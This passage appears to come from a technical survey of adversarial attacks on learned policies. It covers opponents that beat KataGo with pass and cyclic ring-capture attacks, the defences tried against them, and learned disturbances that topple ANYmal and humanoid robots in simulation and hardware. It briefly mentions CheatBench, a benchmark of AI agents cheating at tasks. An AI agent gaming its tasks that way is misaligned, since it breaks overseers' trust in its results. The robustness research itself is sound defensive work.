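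S2C also had an exploitability of 0.11, compared with 0.54 to 0.75 for the other methods. Exploitability here is the strongest opponent's share of wins minus its share of losses, so 0.11 corresponds to about 55 wins and 45 losses in 100 games without draws. But the opponents came from the nine sets of policies already in the comparison, and Wu and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the finished S2C policies. Such an adversary can do much better than existing opponents. In the 2019 experiments, the runner in You Shall Not Pass lost 47 per cent of games to its normal opponent and 86 per cent to an adversary trained against it. The low figure is good evidence of strong general play by S2C, but its true exploitability could be much higher.

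Wu and colleagues also tested the attack-and-defence game on a real robot against a human, with ten trials in each role. S2C succeeded in seven trials as attacker and seven as defender, and it avoided safety violations in eight attacking trials and nine defending trials. The best rival method succeeded in five trials as attacker and six as defender. The samples are too small to separate the two methods with confidence, but the robot coped with human manoeuvres that it had not met in training. A person also has far less opportunity to find a weakness in ten rounds than an adversary has in 20 million steps of practice.

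## Opponents that defeat superhuman Go programs

The simulated humanoids that lost to kneeling and collapsing opponents were poor athletes by human standards, so better training might have been enough to make them robust. The board game Go provides a test. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public in 2022, plays far better than any human and learned from about 57 million games against itself. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents that beat it almost every time.

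### Groups, capture and search

Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group captures it and removes it from the board. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, so the opponent needs four stones to capture it. Players may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the computer rules in these experiments, players score a point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point that only their stones surround.

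KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network takes the board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses these outputs to build a tree of possible continuations. Each visit adds roughly one position to the tree, so more visits mean more lookahead. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network they attacked plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with about 128 or more visits per move.

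KataGo's search makes it harder to defeat than the humanoids, which acted directly on their networks' output. If KataGo's network misjudges a position, the search may still reveal the mistake by looking a few moves ahead. The adversary also has very few options, since it can only place a stone or pass.

### An attacker that models its victim

As in the robot games, Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained the adversary on games against it. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. The adversary's network started from random values and was much smaller than KataGo's, with 6 blocks of layers instead of 40.

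The adversary also searches. When it is the adversary's turn in position $x$, the search follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)} .$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimated result of the positions explored after move $c$, $\hat\pi(c)$ is the network's probability for that move, and $S$ is roughly the number of positions explored from a given point. The first term favours moves that have led to good positions, the second favours promising moves that the search has hardly tried, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

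An ordinary search models the opponent as choosing replies that lower the searching player's value, so it favours moves that hold up against strong replies. Wang and colleagues instead draw each reply from KataGo's own network. Suppose a trap wins unless KataGo gives one particular answer, and KataGo's network gives that answer 2 per cent of the time. An ordinary search would reject the trap because a good player would escape it, whereas the modified search would give it a 98 per cent chance of winning.

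This model leaves out KataGo's search, so it underestimates how well KataGo will reply. A more accurate version simulates that search at every reply, but this multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. Wang and colleagues mostly used the simpler model, with 600 visits per move for the adversary.

A random network loses every game to KataGo, which makes it hard to learn what works. Training therefore started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones whenever the adversary won often enough. The adversary could also learn from lost games, because its training included side tasks such as predicting which player would own each point at the end of the game.

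### An attack that depends on the scoring rules

The first adversary secured one corner and left scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. Human players would call those stones dead, meaning their owner can't save them. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the dead stones still on the board. Because of those stones, KataGo scored nothing for the empty points around them and lost. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by 135 points on average, but it lost by 86 one move later.

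This pass attack won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with about 0.1 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. Its win rate was only 15 per cent when KataGo searched with 8 visits, and the attack stopped working at 32. The fully trained adversary won only about 22 per cent of its games against an earlier version of KataGo, even when that version played without search.

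KataGo would have won these games under human rules, in which players agree on which stones are dead before they count. It still made a real mistake under the computer rules used in these games, because its training had included those rules and Wang and colleagues had switched off its optional settings for human-style play.

The researchers stopped the pass attack by forbidding KataGo to pass while it still had a legal move outside its own secure territory. The adversary then lost every game. But the patch created a new weakness, because in some positions whoever moves first loses stones and passing is correct. Another adversary learned to set up such positions, and it beat the patched KataGo but not the original. The pass attack is close to a quirk, since a little search or a single hand-written rule stops it.

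### Capturing a ring

Wang and colleagues then trained an adversary against the patched KataGo, and the adversary learned a different attack. It places a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join into a ring, which the adversary slowly encloses from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring with simple moves, such as capturing the small group inside it. Instead, KataGo plays elsewhere until the adversary can capture the ring, which decides the game.

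For most of the game, KataGo typically predicts with over 99 per cent confidence that it will win, and it often changes its estimate only one move before the capture. In one game the researchers analysed, it could have saved the ring at any time until move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find.

This cyclic attack also beat the original, unpatched KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary wins |
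|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary played only 50 games at 10 million visits, so its true win rate there could be between about 58 and 84 per cent. But KataGo is far above human level at this setting, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

More search helps KataGo but does not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made its losing move after 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. In five positions from games it had lost at a million visits per move, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits. Part of the reason is that the adversary had learned to set up captures that KataGo had to look further ahead to see. In games against KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came 8.4 moves after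 KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 in games against weaker search.

Wang and colleagues estimated that training the adversary took 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) raised the estimate of KataGo's training computation in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, which lowers the figure to 10 per cent. After about half its training, the adversary won 94 per cent of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

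### Other programs and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues ran the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than those of its actual opponent, and even the best humans almost never beat either program.

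The results from human players are more convincing. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and then used the attack himself without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, an online Go server, and also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start. With that advantage, a human professional would be almost certain to beat any opponent. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move each. Other players have since used the attack against programs including ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt.

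Pelrine played the attack from memory, so he couldn't have relied on reproducing an exact pattern of stones to which one network happened to be sensitive. His wins therefore show that the weakness concerns a general type of position. The attack also worked against other programs, which shows that separately trained networks share the weakness. The robot games provided much weaker evidence of a shared weakness because the researchers had only one runner to attack in You Shall Not Pass.

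The adversary is a poor Go player and beats superhuman programs only by exploiting a weakness that humans don't share. One of the authors, a Go novice, beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level in more than 2,300 public games on KGS.

Ring-shaped groups are very rare in normal play. As far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited the weakness before, although many players and professionals had used KataGo since 2019. The attack therefore fails the earlier test of natural probability. It also fails the test of random disturbances, because hand-written attacks that play random moves hardly ever beat KataGo once it searches. It passes the tests of transfer, reproduction and recurrence after repair. The failure is unlikely when a player uses KataGo to analyse ordinary games, but it became much more likely for a bot on a public server once people had read about the attack and could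 cause it deliberately.

### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, David Wu, KataGo's creator, began training it against the attack by starting about 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions he had selected from the adversary's games. By May 2023 the original adversary won only 6 per cent of games against a new KataGo network, even when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo searching with 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings of stones.

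Tseng and colleagues tested whether more thorough defences would withstand attack. They attacked two later networks from KataGo's own programme, then built two defences of their own. The table's last column compares the total computation used to create the adversary with the total used to create its victim.

| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits | Adversary wins | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
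| Constructed positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Constructed positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Iterated adversarial training | Cyclic | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The December 2023 network, which had trained for a year on constructed positions, lost to a new cyclic adversary. This adversary almost always built the same shape inside the ring, perhaps because the defence had left fewer openings. In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training, and by May the attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary, which captures larger, oblong rings. They started from an older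 adversary and used about 0.7 per cent of the computation used to train the May network. The new adversary also did better than the previous one against the December network, winning 35 per cent of games, so the higher win rate at 65,536 visits does not mean that KataGo had become weaker.

The gift attack is the one clear exception to the cyclic pattern. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier board positions then prevents KataGo from recapturing, which brings a dead group of the adversary's back to life. The attack won no games against the 2022 network or the transformer, even when they used only 4 visits, and Pelrine could reproduce it only against KataGo without search. These results suggest that the attack exploits a quirk, although Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudge positions from the attack.

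For iterated adversarial training, Tseng and colleagues started from the 2022 network and alternated between training the victim and training an adversary for nine rounds. In each round, the victim played 18 per cent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then a new adversary trained against the improved victim. With enough search, the final victim lost only a few per cent of games against all the adversaries from earlier rounds. But the ninth adversary, which no victim had trained against, won 42 per cent of games against the final victim at 65,536 visits.

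The defence provided some protection. Two adversaries that had never played the intermediate victims won 81 and 91 per cent of games against the final victim at 512 visits, but only 4 and 5 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues warn that more training might have improved these adversaries, since the original cyclic adversary made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly improved. The defence also weakened ordinary play, as the final victim lost 66 per cent of games to the undefended 2022 network at 4,096 visits.

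Finding attacks took most of the computation in this procedure, with the adversaries needing 18 times as much as the victims over the nine rounds. The rings these adversaries built all look much the same to a human, and capturing the group inside defeats every one of them. The victims learned to handle each variation but did not learn this general defense.

The ninth adversary also won 36 per cent of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, which it had not trained against. The two victims were trained with different defences, so this result is further evidence of a weakness that neither defence removed. However, both victims come from the KataGo training programme, so they are less independent of each other than KataGo and Leela Zero are.

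### Why rings confuse the networks

Wu's explanation is that the network overcounts the liberties of ring-shaped groups. Information about a group passes from point to point through the network's layers, and in a ring it may travel all the way round to where it started. Because the network cannot detect that it has already counted those liberties, it would then count them several times and rate the group as very safe.

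Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring itself matters by changing one or two stones to break it without changing the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. Inside the network, the difference was clearest in two or three of the 256 channels of layer 26. The same channels changed most when KataGo trained on cyclic positions, which links them to the mistake. However, the mistake may originate earlier, because networks with and without that training differed markedly from about layer 21.

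KataGo and the other programs known to be vulnerable at that point probably all used convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points in each layer. Convolution was therefore a plausible cause of the vulnerability. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program learned only from its own games and used none of KataGo's weights or game records. It reached roughly the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals.

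The transformer had the same weakness. The original cyclic adversary won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits, and a retrained version won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. The relative computation in the table is high partly because the transformer had trained only briefly. Pelrine also beat it with a cyclic attack, which he found the easiest of his reproductions.

A position on an 11-by-11 board shows how specific the error is. Black is winning, but after 512 search visits the transformer gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning. Swapping one stone to break the ring cut that estimate to 1.7 per cent. With 2,048 visits, the transformer also judged the original position correctly. A board this small should need less long-range analysis than a full-size one, so the size of the ring is unlikely to be the whole problem.

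Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that only plays against copies of itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistake. This fits the fact that separately trained programs share the weakness. But their transformer also kept KataGo's input features, output layers and search, so the experiment does not show that self-play is the cause. Lack of practice with rings can't fully explain the weakness either, since the defended networks had practised on many and still failed on new variations.

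A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, an Alignment Forum post about these experiments, suggested another cause for the success of the gift attack and one of the weaker cyclic attacks: the loss may lie just too many moves ahead for the network to detect. Both attacks succeed much less often when the victim searches more, which is consistent with this explanation. It fits the strongest cyclic attacks less well, because they still often succeed at 65,536 visits.

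### KataGo since 2024

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. According to KataGo's news posts, its public training run and software releases continued in 2025, and by early August 2026 it had also released transformer-based networks. These misread complicated fights less often, according to *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei. Better ordinary analysis does not show that the new networks resist adversarial attacks, because KataGo's ordinary analysis was already excellent in 2022, when the cyclic attack won 97 per cent of games.

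The earlier transformer experiment suggests that a new architecture does not by itself remove the weakness. But the transformer had only 16 layers and far less training than KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper one would not have it. The 2024 win rates may therefore not hold for KataGo's current networks.

*CheatBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents cheat at their tasks, still uses the older design for its Go opponent, a KataGo network with the same architecture as the December 2023 and May 2024 victims.

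Tseng and colleagues think a full defence may still be possible, since defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute. They propose finding attacks with less compute, so that a program can train against many more of them, and using training methods that expose it to a wider variety of opponents. Another option is to let the victim keep learning while it is under attack, since the adversary's main advantage is that its victim never changes.

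## Learned attacks on walking robots, in simulation and on hardware

A walking robot trains in a simulator that only approximates real physics, so a fall found there may depend on an error in the simulator. To test whether attacks carry over to hardware, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained adversaries against two controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot of about 50 kilograms, and then ran one of the attacks on the real robot.

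The simpler controller is a small network that uses only readings from the robot's own body. The other also uses a height map of the ground and a memory of past readings. The winning team used this second controller in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US government contest for robots in underground environments, and it rarely failed in the field. Both controllers stayed fixed while the adversaries trained against them.

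### Small errors that change gradually

Against the competition controller, the adversary could use three channels:

| Channel | Largest disturbance | Largest change per step of 0.02 s |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity command | 0.5 m/s in any horizontal direction, 0.5 rad/s turning | 0.05 m/s, 0.05 rad/s |
| Orientation reading | 3° of error in roll, pitch and yaw | 0.3° |
| Force on the feet | 15 N | 1.5 N |

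Shi and colleagues chose these limits from experience with robots in the field. A force of 15 newtons is about 3 per cent of the robot's weight and represents a stumble or a slip. The adversary did not alter the joint readings, because modern joint sensors have negligible errors.

With $\theta_i$ for the weights in layer $i$ of the adversary's network, the objective is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\left(-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}} + r_t^{\text{aux}}\right)\right] - \lambda \prod_i \lVert \theta_i \rVert_\infty .$$

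The adversary loses 1 point for every step on which the robot has not failed. Since a fall may be rare at first, it also receives smaller rewards for bringing the robot closer to one:

$$r_t^{\text{aux}} = c_1\, g_z + c_2\,(\omega_x^2 + \omega_y^2) + c_3 \sum_j \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\text{lim},j}} - 1\right).$$

Here $g_z$ is −1 when the robot stands upright and rises as it tips over, $\omega_x$ and $\omega_y$ are the body's roll and pitch speeds, and $\tau_j$ is the torque at joint $j$. To cause falls, Shi and colleagues set the three weights to 0.1, 0.05 and 5. The adversary then earns 0.2 points per step when the robot rolls at 2 radians per second, and 0.5 when it pushes one motor 10 per cent over its torque limit.

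The last term of the objective is a smoothness penalty on the product of the norms of the adversary's layers. Without it, the adversary switched back and forth between the largest positive and negative disturbances, which real sensor errors seldom do. The product is an upper bound on how much the adversary's output can change for a given change in its input. If three layers have norms of 2, 3 and 1, for example, a change of 0.01 in the readings can change the output by at most 0.06. Penalizing the product therefore favours disturbances that build up gradually as the robot moves. Even with this penalty, the attacks caused falls in simulation.

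### Random pushes, learned pushes and human pushes

Shi and colleagues compared the adversary with four standard push tests on the simple controller. The robot walked forward at 0.4 metres per second on flat ground, and every method could push its body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. The standard tests applied a constant random push, a new random push every two seconds, a full-strength push in a new random direction every two seconds, or a single random shove lasting 0.2 seconds. None of them caused a fall in 1,000 trials, but the learned adversary made the robot fall every time.

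Besides choosing its pushes well, the adversary could change them at every control step, but this second advantage does not explain its success. Shi and colleagues trained another controller under random forces of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second, and a learned adversary with the same force limit still made it fall. This took larger forces than it did for a controller trained without random pushes, so domain randomization helped but did not remove the weakness.

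They also invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the simple controller in simulation. Each had five minutes to push the robot, with the same maximum force, and change its sideways and turning commands, all using joysticks. Three of the volunteers made it fall. For comparison, the researchers trained an adversary that had no access to the joint readings and could act only five times a second, since people cannot move a joystick much faster.

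| Attacker | Average time until the fall | Average roll speed in the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer 1 | 4.0 s | 1.77 rad/s |
| Volunteer 2 | 5.8 s | 1.53 rad/s |
| Volunteer 3 | 11.5 s | 2.80 rad/s |
| Learned adversary | 1.38 s | 5.04 rad/s |

The contest gives little evidence about whether people could match the adversary with more practice, because five minutes is far less than the adversary's training time. The volunteers behind the three successes found their own way to make the robot fall, whereas Kellin Pelrine learned his attack on KataGo by studying an adversary's games. The controller's weakness to pushes and commands is therefore not specific to one learned attacker, even if the volunteers' falls differed in detail from the adversary's.

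### The same attack on the real robot

Shi and colleagues could not reproduce precisely timed forces on the real ANYmal, so for the hardware test they trained an adversary that altered only velocity commands and orientation readings, both of which can be changed through software. The robot walked on flat ground under the competition controller.

With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the attack destabilized both the simulated and the real robot. When the researchers scaled the errors down to at most 2 degrees, both stayed up. Because the simulation and hardware agreed at both settings, a quirk of the simulator is an unlikely explanation for the failure. A fall alone would have been weaker evidence, since a simulator that made the robot much too fragile would probably have predicted a fall at 2 degrees as well.

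Shi and colleagues checked whether such errors are realistic by comparing the robot's own orientation estimate with motion-capture measurements. During a walk on flat indoor ground, the estimate was sometimes off by almost 3 degrees. Errors tend to be larger on slippery or uneven ground and when something pushes the robot. The researchers conclude that the risk of such failures in operation is "non-negligible".

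The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence for transfer. An error of 3 degrees is common enough to appear in a short recording, but the attack needs errors in particular directions at particular moments, together with commands that make them worse. If the harmful pattern of errors and the harmful pattern of commands each occur in one minute out of 1,000, independently of each other, they coincide in one minute out of a million, or about once in two years of continuous walking. They could coincide much more often if abrupt commands also disturb the orientation estimate. Shi and colleagues did not estimate the probability of the whole sequence, as adaptive stress testing would require. Long recordings of estimator errors and commands from robots at work would help to estimate it.

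The hardware test has other limits. It did not include the forces on the feet, so the attacks that used all three channels were tested only in simulation. The researchers stopped the real robot before it hit the ground, to avoid damage. Their snapshots show it toppling much as the simulated one did, but don't strictly rule out a late recovery. The researchers report whether the attack worked at each error size, but give no failure rate over repeated hardware trials.

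### Which parts of the attack were needed

In simulation, adversaries that stayed within the limits could not make the competition controller fall using only one channel, whether commands, orientation errors or forces. Every combination of two channels succeeded, as did all three together. A developer who tested each channel separately would have judged the controller safe. This fits the view of Shi and colleagues that a well-developed controller usually fails through several causes at once. Because such a failure requires disturbances to coincide, it is rarer in use than any one of them.

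Changing the reward mattered as much as changing the channels:

| Adversary's reward | Training iterations to converge | Robot falls |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 240 | Yes |
| Negative of the robot's own reward | 320 | No |
| No penalty while the robot is up | 280 | No |
| No reward for tilting or shaking | 650 | Yes |
| No reward for excessive torque | 720 | Yes |

The zero-sum adversary made the robot follow its commands badly and strain its motors, but it did not make the robot fall. A fall gives the robot a reward of zero, whereas bad walking gives it penalties. For example, if the robot loses 0.1 points per step by walking badly and 500 steps remain, an adversary rewarded for the robot's losses gains 50 points by keeping it on its feet and nothing by knocking it over. This is a practical example of the mismatch between task reward and safety described earlier. A developer who used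 only the zero-sum reward could have mistaken the lack of falls for robustness.

The rewards for tilting, shaking and torque were not essential, but without them training took nearly three times as long. With different reward weights, the adversary instead made the robot's body hit a front leg or overloaded a knee motor. Each training run tends to settle on one kind of attack, so finding several kinds requires several runs.

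In simulation, an adversary that received information about the terrain adapted its attack to it. On stairs, it turned the robot towards an edge before making it fall, whereas on flat ground it attacked without turning the robot first. Shi and colleagues also trained an adversary against a conventional controller for the Unitree A1, another four-legged robot. That controller plans movements with a physical model and has no trained policy, but attacks on its commands and sensor readings within the same limits still made it fail. Vulnerability to such attack sequences is therefore not limited to neural networks. However, the researchers trained a new adversary for this controller instead of reusing the attack found for ANYmal, so the two controllers may fail for different reasons.

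### Repairing the controller

Shi and colleagues repaired the competition controller by training it further from its existing weights. A simulated robot had a 5 per cent chance of facing the learned adversary, with all three channels, instead of the usual random disturbances. They kept this probability low because an adversary that easily causes falls can make a controller too cautious.

The repair did little harm to ordinary walking. On flat ground, rough ground, stairs and random stones, the average error in following a commanded speed changed by less than 0.01 metres per second. Average joint torque fell by 1.76 newton-metres on rough ground and changed by less than half a newton-metre on the other three terrains.

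A newly trained adversary then failed to make the robot fall under the repaired controller, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. This held in simulation and on the real robot, which an operator was also pushing. On a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the robot kept its balance with the repaired controller but soon lost it with the original. No adversary chose those surfaces, so the improvement suggests that the attacks had exposed a weakness that also affects balance on them. The comparison consists of demonstrations, without counts of successes and falls.

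The failed re-attack is encouraging but could reflect a poor search. Experiments on the simple controller also show that one repair can leave a similar weakness open. Shi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of it with random pushes only from roughly the front and back. The first adversary made the robot fall by pushing it leftward. Fine-tuning on that attack helped against leftward pushes, but a second adversary found that the robot was still weak against rightward ones. It resisted pushes in both directions better only after another round of fine-tuning. A developer could easily think to add the mirror image of a push by hand, but variants of a sequence that combines commands, readings and forces may be harder to guess.

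### An adversary that attacks only sometimes

A humanoid is easier to knock over than a four-legged robot because it has a higher centre of gravity and a smaller base of support. The word "adversarial" has more than one meaning in this field. *ADP* (2026) uses it for training that matches the robot's dynamics to a reference distribution, as in imitation learning, with no disturbance agent.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, trained a disturbance agent for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. It can alter the robot's sensor readings, its height map of the ground, the commands to its joints and the strength of its motors. At each step it also chooses $b_t$, which is 1 if it attacks and 0 if it does not, and it maximizes

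$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \hat R_t\right] - \lambda \sum_t b_t ,$$

where $\hat R_t$ rewards falls, tilting, shaking and vertical motion. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, an attack pays only if it is expected to raise the total reward by more than 0.1. The adversary learned to leave the robot alone on flat ground and to attack briefly as it began to climb stairs.

This restraint helped training. A protagonist trained against constant attacks became cautious, and as the permitted disturbances grew, its undisturbed performance fell below that of one trained with domain randomization. Selective attacks reduced that performance less. Too much restraint also hurt training. For whole-body motion, performance improved as $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1 but declined as it rose further to 10, because the adversary then hardly attacked.

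The comparison policy trained under random disturbances of the same kinds and the same maximum size, a control that the 2017 experiments of Pinto and colleagues lacked. In simulation, the randomly trained policy succeeded in 94.4 per cent of trials under random disturbances and in none under the learned attack. The adversarially trained policy succeeded in 97.4 and 95.7 per cent. Zhang, Cao and colleagues then tested both walking policies on a real G1, with 20 trials on each terrain:

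| Terrain | Random disturbances in training | Adversary in training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Over all five terrains, the randomly trained policy succeeded in 64 of 100 trials and the other policy in 90. The published version, *Keep On Going* (2026), reports a 40 per cent improvement, which matches the relative increase from 64 to 90. The difference is too large to be luck in the trials, although on grass it was only three trials. The height map tended to miss thin ridges where two terrains met. The randomly trained policy often tripped over these ridges, but the other policy coped with them.

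This is some of the best evidence that training against an adversary helps in ordinary conditions, since nobody was attacking the real robot. The adversarially trained policy also did better in a separate test, finishing a 48-second dance in which the randomly trained policy lost stability after 26 seconds. Part of the gain may instead come from additional practice, because adversarial training started from an already trained policy. The difference could also reflect variation between training runs, which repeated trials with one policy do not measure.

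### The robot's own arms as the disturbance

A humanoid disturbs its own balance whenever it moves its arms. In *Adversarial Locomotion and Motion Imitation for Humanoid Policy Learning*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) used these disturbances to train the legs of a full-size Unitree H1-2, with the upper body as the adversary. When they trained that adversary directly, it ended episodes early or hit the legs with the arms.

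They therefore replaced it with recorded human movements, sorted by how soon each made the robot fall. Training began with easy, scaled-down movements. The robot moved on to harder ones if it stayed up for an average of at least 80 per cent of the maximum time, and otherwise went back to easier ones. The legs and upper body trained in alternating rounds, each under disturbances from the other.

In the hardest simulated test, fast walking on rough ground, the robot survived 87 per cent of trials after one round of training, 92 per cent after two and 97 per cent after three. Without the gradual increase in difficulty, it survived 85 per cent. More rounds also meant more training, so the adversarial scheme may not account for all of the gain. The hardware evidence consists of demonstrations of the H1-2 walking while moving its arms.

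This method is less suited to finding the worst case, but it makes up for that with more realistic disturbances, which are arm movements that people make and that the robot may have to copy. A fall during one of these movements is more likely to matter in use than a fall under an arbitrary sequence of forces.

In *HAFO*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) combined arm movements with random outside forces that grew during training. On a real G1 carrying 1 kilogram in one hand, the average arm-joint error was 0.16 radians, compared with 0.40 for a version trained without the force curriculum. The curriculum had no clear effect on walking, where the speed errors were 0.40 metres per second with it and 0.43 without it, a difference smaller than the variation within each test.

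### Better random disturbances and a sense of force

An adversary's advantage over domain randomization also depends on how good the randomization is. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, kept the disturbances random but made them depend on what the robot was doing. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws random weights for a small neural network, which turns the robot's state into extra torques of up to 50 newton-metres at the joints and forces of up to 80 newtons on the body. Unlike a learned adversary, the network is never trained to find the robot's weaknesses.

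Such disturbances can resemble simulator errors more closely than independent random pushes can. Unmodelled stiffness in a joint, for example, acts like a torque that grows with the joint's angle, and unmodelled damping acts like one that grows with its speed. The network receives joint angles and speeds as inputs, so it can produce both patterns.

Cha and colleagues tested the method on TOCABI, a humanoid robot 180 centimetres tall that weighs about 100 kilograms. In simulation, under the same variations in mass, friction and other parameters that domain randomization had used in training, policies trained with the random networks succeeded in 99.7 per cent of 2,048 trials and policies trained with domain randomization in 94.1 per cent. With wider variations, the rates were 98.4 and 89.5 per cent. On the real robot, both methods worked on the laboratory floor. The robot also crossed a soft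 gym mat 6 centimetres thick with every policy trained with the random networks, but fell with every policy trained with domain randomization.

These results weaken the case that a robot needs a learned adversary to cope with unfamiliar ground. The humanoid that did badly on stairs and slopes had trained with ordinary randomization, and it might have done somewhat better with richer random disturbances. Neither Cha and colleagues nor Zhang, Cao and colleagues compared the two approaches directly.

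A robot can also become more robust by measuring a disturbance while it happens. Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, estimate outside forces from the difference between how a G1 moves and how a physical model predicts that it should move. The estimate $\hat\tau$ follows the true disturbance $\tau$ according to

$$\frac{d\hat\tau}{dt} = K(\tau - \hat\tau),$$

and the policy receives it as an extra input. A comparison policy had the same training, including random forces, but no estimate. In simulation, the policy with the estimate followed its commanded speed better and drifted less, even under pulls of 60 newtons when training had stopped at 40. On the real robot, Lyu and colleagues attached weights of 1 to 4 kilograms to one hand. The policy with the estimate leaned away from the load and walked straighter at every weight, while the other leaned towards it.

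The method is less suited to sudden pushes. On hardware $K$ is 3 per second, so by the end of a 0.2-second push the estimate has reached only $1-e^{-0.6}$, or 45 per cent, of the true force, and a filter delays it further. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this delay. An adversary attacking this policy would probably do best with short pushes, which tests with slow loads and steady pulls do not cover.

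### Falls that the simulator cannot reproduce

In *Not an Accident* (2026), researchers first found attacks on safety filters for humanoids in simulation. They then rebuilt one randomly chosen scene for each filter around a real robot, using only its upper body and stationary obstacles. They conclude that the attacks were not merely artefacts of the simulator. Scenes with moving obstacles were too hard to reproduce accurately, so it remains unclear whether the same is true of attacks in those scenes.

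The reverse error, in which a simulator hides a real failure, is harder to detect by attacking the simulated robot. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) reports such a case with Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics. The real robot fell backwards when it should have walked backwards. The researchers adjusted the simulator to match data from the hardware but found no settings that reproduced the fall. With controllers retrained in the adjusted simulator, the real robot still fell in the same way. An adversary in that simulator might never have found this failure.

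## Training a safety critic on failures the adversary finds

Shi and colleagues retrained the controller on the falls that their adversary caused. A safety critic learns little from a controller that rarely fails, so a developer can also use these falls to train the critic. If each fall provides 25 unsafe steps, an adversary that makes the robot fall in half of 100,000 episodes provides 1.25 million unsafe steps, compared with 25 from a robot that falls once.

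Training on attacked episodes instead of ordinary ones also changes what the critic estimates. It learns whether some disturbance within the budget could cause a fall, however improbable that disturbance is, rather than whether a fall is likely.

### From a safety margin to a worst-case value

*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) describes a training method that several later ones build on. The designer first defines the failure set, which contains every state the system must never enter. The designer also chooses a safety margin $g(x)$, a function that is negative inside the failure set and zero or positive outside it. For a car, $g$ can be the distance to the nearest obstacle.

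The margin describes only the present moment. Suppose a car is 2 metres from a wall, so its margin is 2 metres whatever its speed. It can brake at 3.5 metres per second squared, but a disturbance can weaken its braking by up to 0.5. At 3 metres per second, the car needs at most 1.5 metres to stop, so it can always keep at least 0.5 metres from the wall. At 4 metres per second, it may need 2.67 metres, so the driver can no longer rule out a crash.

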